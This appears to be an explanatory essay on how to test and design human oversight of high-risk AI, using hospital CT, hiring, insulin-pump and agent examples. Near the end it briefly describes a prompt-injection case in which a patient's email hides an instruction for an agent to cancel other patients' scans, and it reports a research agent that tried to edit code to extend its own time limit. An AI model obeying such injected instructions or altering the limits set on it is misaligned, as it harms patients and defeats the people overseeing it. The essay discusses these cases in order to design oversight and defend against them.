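The AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't say how to measure effectiveness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two approaches, checklists and experiments. With a checklist, an auditor could check whether the overseer knows about automation bias and has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system accurately.

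A checklist takes little effort to complete and can reveal gaps, such as untrained overseers, that would leave little point in running an experiment. Writing down the oversight arrangement can also expose unclear duties. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their own template for a hiring system, they noticed that the system had two official overseers, each of whom might leave the work to the other. But a completed checklist doesn't show whether the steps an organisation has taken worked.

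Some plausible checklist items, such as experience with AI tools, may be poor guides to performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants used a coding agent on short programming tasks, some of which contained a fault that the supplied checks did not reveal. Success in fixing these faults had no measurable link to experience with AI agents, but it was linked to skill in the programming language. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people.

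An experiment measures performance directly, but only under the conditions tested. Langer and colleagues point out that experiments require expertise in psychology, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat experiments as systems and staff change. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures.

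Some requirements also have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an experimenter who wants to plant an unfair output must first choose a definition.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It may be safer to use the checklist to decide whether an arrangement is ready for an experiment. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. This is a good reason to set the pass mark before the test.

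### Planting known errors

Airports already test security officers with planted errors during their normal work. Software projects images of guns, knives and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices them. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

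A hospital could adapt this method for its head CT tool. The procedure proposed below combines the airport practice with the experiments that Langer and colleagues describe.

1. **Choose real cases.** Staff select past scans for which later evidence, such as a repeat scan, has established the right answer.
2. **Plant errors.** They attach wrong outputs to some of these scans, copying mistakes that the tool has made before. These should include both missed bleeds and false alarms.
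3. **Use a realistic rate.** The share of wrong outputs should be close to the share in normal use.
4. **Hide the planted cases.** Overseers know that the hospital runs tests, but not which cases belong to them. They work at their usual pace.
5. **Ask what is wrong.** An override counts as a catch only if the overseer identifies the actual fault.
6. **Compare with the tool alone.** Staff score the outputs before and after the overseer's review.

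If the hospital mixes planted cases into a live queue, someone must also make sure that none of them reaches a real patient's record.

The fifth step comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models as overseers of other language models. It calls catching an error for the right reason a "right-reason hit". If the reason didn't have to be right, an overseer who rejected nearly everything would seem to understand every error.

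### What 200 cases can show

Suppose a radiologist reviews 200 of the tool's outputs, 20 of which are wrong. She overrules 12 of the wrong outputs and 9 of the 180 correct ones. Her hit rate is 12/20, or 60%, and her false-override rate is 9/180, or 5%. As in the earlier example with the same rates, she raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5%.

Both rates depend partly on how suspicious she is. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tests, separates her suspicion from her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It assumes that each output looks wrong to her to some degree. Her impressions of correct outputs form a bell curve, and her impressions of wrong outputs form a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher on the scale of how wrong an output looks. She overrules an output if her impression passes a threshold called her *criterion*.

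The *sensitivity index*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the radiologist, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. If wrong and correct outputs looked the same to her, d′ would be 0.

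If she became more suspicious without getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, her d′ would still be 1.9, but both rates would rise, for example to 85% and 20%. She would catch 17 errors and spoil 36 correct outputs, so accuracy would fall to 80.5%. An overseer with a low d′ needs more training or better information, while one whose criterion is misplaced needs clearer guidance on how bad each kind of mistake is.

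Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why testers should measure false overrides as well as catches. They asked five language models to check recommendations, some of which came with an account of how another model had supposedly verified them. On average, the overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the account. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of *correct* recommendations that one overseer rejected rose from 58% to 96%. People may react differently, but a test that counted only catches would miss this problem in people too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns that the Act's rule on automation bias could give providers a reason to design systems that lead overseers to correct too much rather than too little.

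The radiologist's hit rate of 60% is an estimate based on only 20 errors. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. If the hospital repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain her true hit rate.

This interval is too wide to support approval on accuracy alone. With a tool that is right 90% of the time and a false-override rate of 5%, her review improves accuracy only if her hit rate is above 45%. The interval extends both below and above 45%, so the hospital can't be confident that she helps. The whole interval would be above 45% only if she had caught at least 14 of the 20 errors. Her false-override rate is uncertain too, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. If it were 9%, she would need a hit rate above 81%.

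The result doesn't show that she is a bad overseer either. The hospital could test her further, but narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points on either side would take around 90 planted errors, or 900 cases at the same error rate. If the tool were wrong only 3% of the time, a realistic test would take 3,000 cases. The hospital could reach that number sooner by pooling the results of several radiologists, but the pooled hit rate might hide one who misses most errors.

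### How planted errors can mislead

A tester could shorten the test by planting errors in a larger share of cases, but people are better at finding things they see often. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when 2% of images contained a target than when 50% did. If half of the test cases contained errors, a radiologist would probably catch a larger share of them than she does at work.

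Planting errors can also improve the performance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls when only a tenth of the displays contained one. The researchers then added displays, many or all of which contained a T, and showed the students afterwards where it had been. The students found more Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. When a later group had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the added displays.

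Searching for letters is much simpler than reading a scan. But if the result carries over, a hospital that planted only missed bleeds might make its radiologists better at catching missed bleeds but no better at catching false alarms. Patients would benefit while the tests continued, but if the tests stopped, the hospital could no longer assume that the measured hit rate held.

Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport security officers to rate images from a sample of 600 that contained projected threats. By these ratings, 34% of the images had visual flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but 8% of images of bags. Officers at that airport caught 88% of projected threats, which could overstate how many real ones they would catch.

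The hit rate can depend heavily on which errors a test uses. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one of the hidden faults 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the errors.

Testers can't avoid these problems by asking overseers how well they did or by counting their checks. Participants made at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35 and fixed it in 28. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the fault.

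### Prediction, first judgements and gradual decline

An overseer who understands a system's limits should be able to predict where it will fail. For a tool that reads scans, a tester could show her a set of scans without the tool's outputs and ask her to mark those it is likely to get wrong. If the tool fails on 20% of the scans she marks and 2% of the others, she knows something useful about its limits. Equal failure rates would mean that her predictions were no better than chance. This test is a proposal based on the AI Act's requirement that overseers can understand a system's capacities and limits.

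Asking a radiologist for her own judgement before she sees an AI tool's output can help explain why she misses errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's, and measuring how many planted faults they catch unaided. Suppose the tool misses a bleed on a scan. If the radiologist first reports the bleed and then accepts the tool's report that there is none, she gave up a correct answer. If she reports no bleed either time, she misread the scan herself. The test is useful even though a similar procedure didn't improve doctors' performance in the heart-sounds experiment.

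Testing whether people notice a gradual decline in a tool's reliability takes longer. Gaube and colleagues note that some warning signs appear only when someone looks at many outputs together. One proposal is to replay past cases over several weeks while slowly lowering the tool's accuracy, and to record when somebody reports a problem. Some test periods should include no decline, to show how often people raise false alarms.

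The test should account for what each person can see. Suppose an AI system's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. A radiologist who checks 50 scans a week would see about five errors instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A safety officer with reliable results for 1,000 scans would see about 100 errors instead of 50. It is fair to expect the officer to notice the decline, but the radiologist should only have to report the errors she finds.

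### Is the authority real?

To know whether an overseer really has the authority described in her job description, an auditor has to see her use it. Crick proposes three tests of whether human involvement is substantive: controllability, authority and contestability. He argues that an override offers little assurance if the organisation discourages people from using it.

The tests below turn these ideas into things that a hospital or employer could try.

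| Test | What the tester looks for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Override drill | Working controls and a correction that arrives in time | A published check, with timing added |
| Follow-up of real overrides | Reversals and penalties | Proposal |
| Cases that depend on values | Whether a permitted decision stands if it differs from the system's | Proposal |
| Review of recorded reasons | Reasons that someone else could check | Regulatory guidance, with a quality test added |
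| Trial appeals | Whether an affected person can get a bad decision changed | Proposal based on legal requirements |

**Override drills.** *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's duties with ways to verify them, such as confirming that a human operator can take control of the system at any time during operation. For a drill, a tester could send a clearly wrong output for an imaginary patient and ask the radiologist on duty to overrule it. The tester should time how long it takes for the ward to see the corrected report, not just how long the radiologist takes to press the button. If the ward usually acts within 10 minutes and the correction takes 15, the radiologist has the right to overrule the tool but can't do so in time to prevent the harm. The hospital should repeat the drill at night and at busy times, when staff may respond more slowly even if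 the controls work just as well.

Organisations can discourage overrides without forbidding them, so a test of the right to overrule should cover what happens after an override. A hospital could follow every override of an AI tool for several months and record whether a manager reversed it and why. It could also check whether overseers who disagreed with the tool later received worse appraisals or shifts than those who didn't. Because a reversal may be justified, experts who don't know how each dispute ended could judge whether the original override was reasonable. If managers reverse reasonable and unreasonable overrides equally often, the overseer's authority is weak. Penalties are harder to detect, especially in a small department, so the hospital would also need to interview overseers confidentially.

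The audit toolkit of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a way to test whether reviewers contribute anything of their own. Its *Human review* section proposes "mystery shopping" exercises that give people deliberately misleading information if they disagree with the AI. The toolkit doesn't describe the procedure in detail, but one version might tell a radiologist that a colleague agreed with the tool, to see whether she sticks to a well-founded override.

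Planted errors can only test decisions that have a right answer, but people also need authority over decisions that accuracy can't settle. Suppose a hiring tool ranks an applicant low because of a five-year career break, and the employer's policy lets managers decide how much such breaks should count. The tester can't mark a manager's decision right or wrong, but can check whether she recognises that she has a choice and whether her decision stands. If her superiors accept every decision that agrees with the tool and question every one that doesn't, she has little discretion in practice. The tester could also give her the same application with a different name to see whether she uses her discretion consistently.

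The ICO's toolkit asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. Experts who don't know the outcome could then judge whether each reason refers to the facts of the case and would justify the decision. An overseer who writes "clinical judgement" every time would fail this test. Overseers should also record reasons for some of the outputs they accept, since accepting an output can be a mistake too.

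The experts also need to know what she saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, asks whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overrode a recommendation, what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, and whether intervention was possible at that moment. The post has no legal authority, but its practical point is sound, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these details later if the software didn't save them.

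UK law lets people contest significant decisions that organisations make without meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation normally has to act on a challenge within one month, or three if the request is complex.

An employer could test its appeals procedure by asking volunteers to apply for a job under agreed test identities and then appeal their rejections, some with good grounds and some without. The tester would record whether the volunteers could find the procedure and whether the well-founded appeals succeeded. Counting real complaints is not enough. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they don't know how to complain or fear the consequences. It recommends also checking how long appeals take, how often they lead to a correction,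 whether the same problem recurs, and whether a different person re-examines the case.

A high success rate suggests that the appeals process works, but it may also mean that many of the original decisions were poor. The ICO says that if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the system may have a problem.

### Override rates and the gap between the two tests

Many organisations can easily calculate how often their overseers overrule a system, but a low rate has several possible explanations. The system may rarely be wrong, the overseers may miss its errors, or they may notice errors but be unable or afraid to overrule the system.

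An override rate can mislead even when it is close to the system's error rate. In the 200-case test, the tool was wrong in 20 cases (10%) and the radiologist overruled it in 21 (10.5%). But she missed 8 of the 20 errors, and 9 of her overrides were mistakes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that if a machine has a measured error rate above zero, an operator who never overrides it is not reviewing its outputs. This claim is too strong when the operator has seen only a small number of cases. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that 50 outputs are all correct, so a perfect overseer would often have nothing to overrule. For 500 outputs the chance is below 1%, and an overseer who never intervened would be worth investigating.

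According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because a reviewer who routinely agrees with a very good system may be right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading any override rate, high or low, alongside reviews of individual cases.

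An overall override rate can also hide decisions that nobody reviewed. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that hiring managers often weighed up the high-scoring candidates but were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring ones. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 applicants. A manager studies those 30 and rejects 10, then rejects the other 70 without reading their applications. Her overall override rate is 10%, but her rate for applicants the tool rejected is zero. Employers should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of recommendation.

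Planted errors and override drills provide different information missing from these figures, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other. In a separate planted-error test, the radiologist only has to identify the wrong outputs, so she would get the same score if the hospital had forbidden her to overrule any of them. In a drill, the tester tells the person being tested that an output is wrong, so a director who can't read a scan could pass. The trainee who spots missed bleeds but isn't allowed to change reports would do well on the first test and fail the second.

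If the hospital plants errors in live work, it should ask overseers whether the output is wrong and, separately, what they would do about it. A radiologist who answers "wrong" but lets the output through has noticed the error, so the tester then needs to find out whether she lacked permission, time, working controls or the willingness to act. This two-question version is a proposal, but without it the results would not distinguish an error that someone missed from one they felt unable to correct.

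### Testing the whole arrangement

Good results on separate tests don't guarantee that the arrangement works as a whole. Suppose the radiologist reviews 80% of outputs before the ward acts on them, catches 60% of the errors in those outputs, and 90% of her corrections take effect in time. If these rates are independent, the arrangement stops only about 43% of the tool's errors (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9).

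*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, evaluates an AI system together with its review policy, using cases set aside for the evaluation. It treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. In their seminar report, Langer and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, alongside measures such as cost and the time taken to resolve a problem.

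A hospital could judge oversight by the harm it prevents, as Gaube and colleagues do, by comparing missed bleeds, needless treatment and delays under two review policies. For example, it could randomly assign weeks in which radiologists check every output immediately and weeks in which they check uncertain outputs first. Removing human review altogether for comparison would probably be unethical, but staff can estimate what the tool would have done alone by running it on past cases. This trial is a proposal based on the published ideas of measuring the whole system and judging it by harm.

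Serious harms are rare, so a trial could run for months without showing a clear difference. Its results also wouldn't reveal why a policy failed. The smaller tests can help with that, for example by showing that radiologists caught the errors but their corrections arrived too late.

The seminar report notes that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. The numbers can't determine that threshold, just as they can't determine how to weigh missed errors against wrong overrides.

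The hospital also has to repeat the tests, since an update to the tool, a new scanner or a heavier caseload could change the results. A short drill might be enough after a change to the reporting software. After a change in how the tool detects bleeds, the hospital would need new planted errors, because the old ones copy mistakes the tool may no longer make.

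## How should a high-stakes deployment be designed around both forms?

For each way an AI system can fail, an organisation needs someone who can recognise the failure and someone with the authority to act on it. They can be different people, as long as the first can reach the second in time. If nobody can fill one of these roles, the organisation has to change how it uses the system, because appointing an overseer doesn't make outputs understandable or slow events down.

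### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. *Compliance* oversight enforces laws and contracts. People in one layer can pass problems they can't solve to another layer.

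Their completed template for the head CT tool divides the work as follows.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Radiologists who report scans | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they look for | A wrong output for one patient | Recurring errors, drift, bias against some patients | Use outside the tool's approval, unacceptable risk |
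| Evidence | The images, the patient's history, earlier scans, the tool's flags and confidence scores | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, reporting times | Audit findings, reports of serious incidents, negligence claims |
| What they may do | Ignore, hide or override the output, and call in other doctors | Restrict or suspend the tool, require an update or retraining | Order changes, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |
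| When | Continuously | Every week or month, and after incidents or updates | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents |

No single layer can spot every problem, so the people in each layer have to share what they know with the others. A director who can't read scans, for example, can still judge when to use his right to suspend the tool if the safety team brings him evidence that it has begun to miss more bleeds.

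The template leaves some important decisions to the hospital. For example, it lists changes in alert rates as a warning sign but doesn't specify how large a change should lead to suspension. Without a threshold, staff may get used to a tool that is slowly getting worse. The hospital could decide in advance to suspend the tool whenever its weekly false alarms reach twice their usual number.

The hospital may have nobody on duty at night who has the right to suspend the tool. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, controllers and their supervisors are allowed to disable a malfunctioning system immediately. A hospital could let the radiologist on duty switch the tool off until the safety team arrives. If she was wrong to do so, patients would lose the tool's help for a few hours, but radiologists would still read every scan.

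In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager sees a warning about bad transcriptions and is allowed to ignore the score for that applicant. But only a technician, who compares scores across groups, can see whether the system gives a whole group lower scores. Compliance officers then judge whether the difference is unfair. The technician and the compliance officers are allowed to stop the system, while the manager has to report the problem to them.

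In automated insulin delivery, a sensor tracks the patient's glucose and a pump adjusts her insulin. The patient is the main real-time overseer. She may override the system or switch it off, and she has information it lacks, such as whether she feels shaky. She can also check a suspicious reading with a finger-prick test. Clinicians review her data and change the settings, and the manufacturer updates the software. Gaube and colleagues don't specify a compliance layer for this example. A complete design would need one, because a patient who discovers a dangerous fault can protect herself but can't make the manufacturer fix everyone else's pump.

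### When nobody can tell whether an output is wrong

Suppose a hospital is offered a new tool that uses a head scan to predict whether a patient will have a stroke within a year. It relies on patterns that no radiologist can see, and it gives no reasons for its predictions. The radiologists would have the right to overrule it but no basis for doing so. The hospital has four main options.

A hospital could look for an independent check on an AI system's risk estimate, such as a second estimate based on the patient's blood pressure and medical history. If the two disagreed, a doctor would know which patients to examine more closely. But the disagreement wouldn't show which estimate was wrong, and two methods that rely on similar data may make the same mistake.

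The hospital could limit the tool to patients like those researchers have tested it on. But this would deny the tool to everyone else, including people with rare conditions who may have few other options. The hospital would also have to notice when a patient falls outside the tested group.

The tool could be restricted to reversible actions. A high score might lead to an earlier check-up, but not to a drug that can cause serious bleeding. This limits the harm from a false alarm but does much less about false reassurance, because a stroke that treatment might have prevented can't be undone.

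Finally, it could **refuse to deploy** the tool. This also has a downside, since doctors predict strokes imperfectly too. If a trial showed that patients did better with the tool even when nobody could check its individual outputs, refusing it would harm them.

The choice should depend largely on whether errors are eventually discovered. The hospital will know within a year who had a stroke, so it could run the tool without acting on its predictions, compare them with what happened, and then allow reversible actions if the results were good. A parole board has a weaker case for this approach, because it never learns what the people it keeps in prison would have done if released. If a tool's errors are serious, irreversible and likely to go undetected, there is a strong case for not deploying it.

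### When nobody can overrule the system in time

Some people, like the Australian aged-care assessors, can see an error but aren't entitled to correct it. The obvious remedy is to give them that right. The objection is that many people overrule systems badly, as most of the bail judges did, and that similar cases may then be treated differently.

A right to pause a decision is a useful compromise. A hospital could let a trainee hold a draft report for 15 minutes while she calls a senior radiologist. If nobody answers, the ward would receive the report with a note that a doctor disputes it. Some holds would delay correct reports, so the hospital should track how often holds are justified.

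In other cases, events move too fast or happen when nobody is watching. An insulin pump keeps adjusting the dose while the patient sleeps. She and her clinician therefore choose the settings in advance, an alarm wakes her if her glucose reaches a dangerous level, and the clinician reviews the data about every three months.

When limits are set in advance, a bad limit repeats its error until somebody reviews it. A pump with the wrong settings, for example, could give too much insulin every night. Reviews therefore have to keep pace with how quickly harm can build up. A review every three months may be enough for slow changes in the patient's health, but only an alarm is fast enough for a dangerous drop in glucose.

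Designers sometimes let the system overrule the person. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, contrasts two approaches in aviation. Airbus chose "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error. Boeing chose "soft automation", in which the pilot can override the system. The drawback of hard automation is that the pilot has less power to protect passengers from a mistake in the system.

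### Why the operator should not be the only overseer

An operator who has to keep the work moving may become less critical of the system she uses. Baum and Laux suggest two remedies for cases where she must also oversee it. One is to add an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer. The other is to show the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark, so that she has a reason to look again.

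Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer shouldn't benefit when an output is approved. If a recruiter's bonus depends on filling jobs quickly, for example, someone else should audit the hiring tool.

Separating the overseers has drawbacks. An outside reviewer knows less about the case and usually sees it later, and each overseer may assume the other has checked. Separation is also sometimes impossible in real time. For example, only the patient or her family is there when an insulin alarm goes off at 3 a.m., so the independent check has to come from the clinician who later reviews the data.

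Independent overseers can also fail, which Laux attributes to lack of competence and bad incentives. An auditor may not understand the tool, or may go easy on a company in the hope that it will hire her again. Laux proposes *institutionalised distrust*, an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argues that democracies earn trust partly by preparing for officials to fail, for instance through regular elections and independent courts. Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this idea. The table applies them to a hospital.

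| Principle | What the hospital might do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show by experiment that its overseers catch errors | People may disagree about what counts as an error, especially in matters of fairness |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years | A new auditor knows less about the tool |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide serious cases | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
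| Limited powers | Have a second skilled body check the auditor | Powers may move to people who know less |
| Accountability | Let patients appeal and take failures to court | Patients need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how well overseers perform | The public may not understand what it publishes |

Laux drew the principles from democratic theory rather than experiments, and designed them mainly for public institutions. Laux is more confident that they would improve incentives than that they would improve competence.

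Accountability could backfire if the hospital applied it carelessly. Laux suggests considering whether to make negligent overseers liable where the law doesn't already. But if doctors are more likely to lose a lawsuit after overruling AI, as some research suggests, more liability could push them to accept whatever the system recommends. Any such rule should treat carelessly accepting an output as seriously as carelessly overriding one.

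### How several people should decide

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification. Laux points out that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements. Accuracy depends on how the judgements are combined as well as on the number of people.

This example keeps the earlier figures of 90% tool accuracy, a 60% hit rate and a 5% false-override rate, and assumes that the radiologists' errors are independent.

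| Who has to agree to overrule the tool | Hit rate | False-override rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist working alone | 60% | 5% | 91.5% |
| Either of two | 84% | 9.75% | 89.6% |
| Both of two | 36% | 0.25% | 93.4% |
| At least two of three | 64.8% | 0.7% | 95.8% |

If either of two radiologists can overrule the tool, they catch many more errors than one would, but they wrongly overrule so many correct outputs that accuracy falls below the tool's own 90%. If both must agree, accuracy rises, but they miss almost two thirds of the tool's errors. A hospital that cares most about missed errors might still prefer the first rule. A majority vote of three radiologists catches more errors than one radiologist and overrules fewer correct outputs, but takes three times as many readings.

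In practice, the gain from a third reader would be smaller because radiologists' errors aren't independent. Radiologists share training, find the same scans difficult and may all have seen the same misleading flag. The hospital can preserve some of that gain by having them record their judgements before they discuss the scan.

### A screening design tested by its results

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested using AI to decide how many people should read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

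For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the usual practice. For the other half, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas. They still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

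Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This is much stronger evidence than a checklist or a laboratory test because it measures results for real patients. It supports using this arrangement for breast screening, but it doesn't show that radiologists were good at overruling the AI. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the comparison can't show whether the radiologists improved on the system's judgement.

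The design also uses the AI's score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. If the system wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist looks at it. Suppose each radiologist would spot 70% of such cancers. One reader would miss 30% of them, while two independent readers would miss only 9%. The overall results suggest that gains elsewhere outweighed this loss, but a hospital that adopts the design should monitor low-scored cases especially closely. It should also let a radiologist request a second reading when she disagrees with a low score.

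### What an AI agent may do without asking

A common safeguard for AI agents is to have them ask a person before they act. This often fails, partly because of approval fatigue and partly because the person may not be able to tell what she is approving. Data & Society describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log, to work out which two US presidential birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. An approval button would have given the user the right to intervene, but not the understanding she needed to use it.

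It makes more sense to base approval requests on what is at stake than to require approval for every action. If an agent takes 300 actions and a person spends 10 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take 50 minutes. If only five of the actions could do serious harm, the reviewer could spend 10 minutes on each of those instead.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying which actions an agent may take alone, requiring explicit verification before consequential ones, and letting people review related actions together as a batch. They would leave checks that need no judgement to software. For an agent that arranges follow-up scans, a hospital could combine these ideas like this:

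| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Look up when a patient's next scan is due | The agent may act alone, and the software keeps a log |
| Draft letters to patients | A clerk reviews the day's letters together before they go out |
| Postpone an urgent scan | A named doctor must approve, after seeing the reason and the alternatives |
| Delete images or change a signed report | The software blocks the action |

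In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that software should enforce such rules by deciding on permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, rather than by trusting the agent broadly at the start. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to move one appointment, and the agent's password opens the whole booking system. The agent is able to cancel every appointment but has permission only to move that one. If the system checks permission before each action, it can allow the move and block the cancellations.

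Such a check should also consider where an instruction came from. A patient's email might contain a hidden instruction for the agent to cancel other people's scans. Surapani and colleagues treat this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as a problem of authority. The sender has no right to cancel those scans, but the agent would cancel them using the clerk's permissions.

They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions from beginning to end. They also identify a major gap in aggregation, the combined effect of many individual actions. For example, an agent that may move any single routine appointment without asking could empty a clinic one appointment at a time. The hospital would need to limit the total number of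 moves as well as each action.

Tying permission to stakes also has other problems. Somebody has to sort the actions in advance and may get it wrong, since even a routine letter can matter a great deal if it goes to the wrong patient. The agent may also try to get around a limit. Data & Society describes a research agent from Sakana AI that hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. Limits therefore need to be kept where the agent can't change them.

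Permissions also don't prevent bad work that stays within the rules. In a biology laboratory that Data & Society studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. The final figures happened to be close enough to pass the test, and the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the steps. Someone who knows the method has to examine at least a sample of an agent's work, even when the answers look right.

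### What a better interface can fix

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with exercises in a university statistics course. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. After about two months, the researchers gave them a new interface that let them filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later, message students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once in response to the tutors' feedback, mainly to shorten its explanations and make its hints less revealing.

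The tutors especially liked the filter, which let them concentrate on more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their reviews mattered. A one-off change wasn't enough to show them that their work had a continuing effect.

A filter could also leave gaps in oversight, because the conversations that tutors find interesting may not be the ones where the assistant goes wrong. An organisation could deal with this by letting overseers choose some cases and assigning others at random.

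The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant ought to behave. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can show people where they disagree and help them discuss it, but someone in charge of the course has to set the standard for how much of a solution a hint should reveal. Otherwise, whichever tutor reviews the conversation will decide.

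This was a small study of a low-stakes task. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, there was no comparison group, and the researchers studied how the work felt to the tutors rather than how many errors they caught. Still, a hospital could easily have the problem they found. A radiologist who reports the same fault every week and never hears back may well stop reporting it.

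### Time, practice and freedom to disagree

An organisation can use simple arithmetic to check whether it has given overseers enough time. If a proper check of a scan takes six minutes, 60 scans take six hours, which leaves two hours of an eight-hour shift for breaks, phone calls and difficult cases. Checking 100 scans would take ten hours. A hospital that assigns 100 scans per shift has in effect decided that its radiologist will not check them all properly, even if its policy requires it. It should hire more people or openly choose which scans get less attention.

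Mitchell and colleagues also recommend mandatory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shared shifts for long or high-stakes work. These measures cost money, and rotation can interrupt someone who knows the case. They make the most sense where people have to stay attentive for hours.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI to protect their skills. Withholding a good tool from patients for practice would be hard to justify, so a hospital could instead have radiologists practice on past scans with known answers, or read some new scans before they see the tool's output. Both take time away from other patients, so managers need to count this practice as part of the job.

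Employers could also monitor overseers for signs of fatigue. If an overseer's reviews get shorter while she approves as many outputs as before, she may have stopped looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge her performance. If it did, she might leave each case open longer without examining it more carefully. It would be safer to use the data only to adjust workloads and breaks.

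Overseers also need to be able to disagree without being punished. Data & Society recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, contest its output or demand that it repeat its work. Naming these people isn't enough if their managers reward speed, so Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

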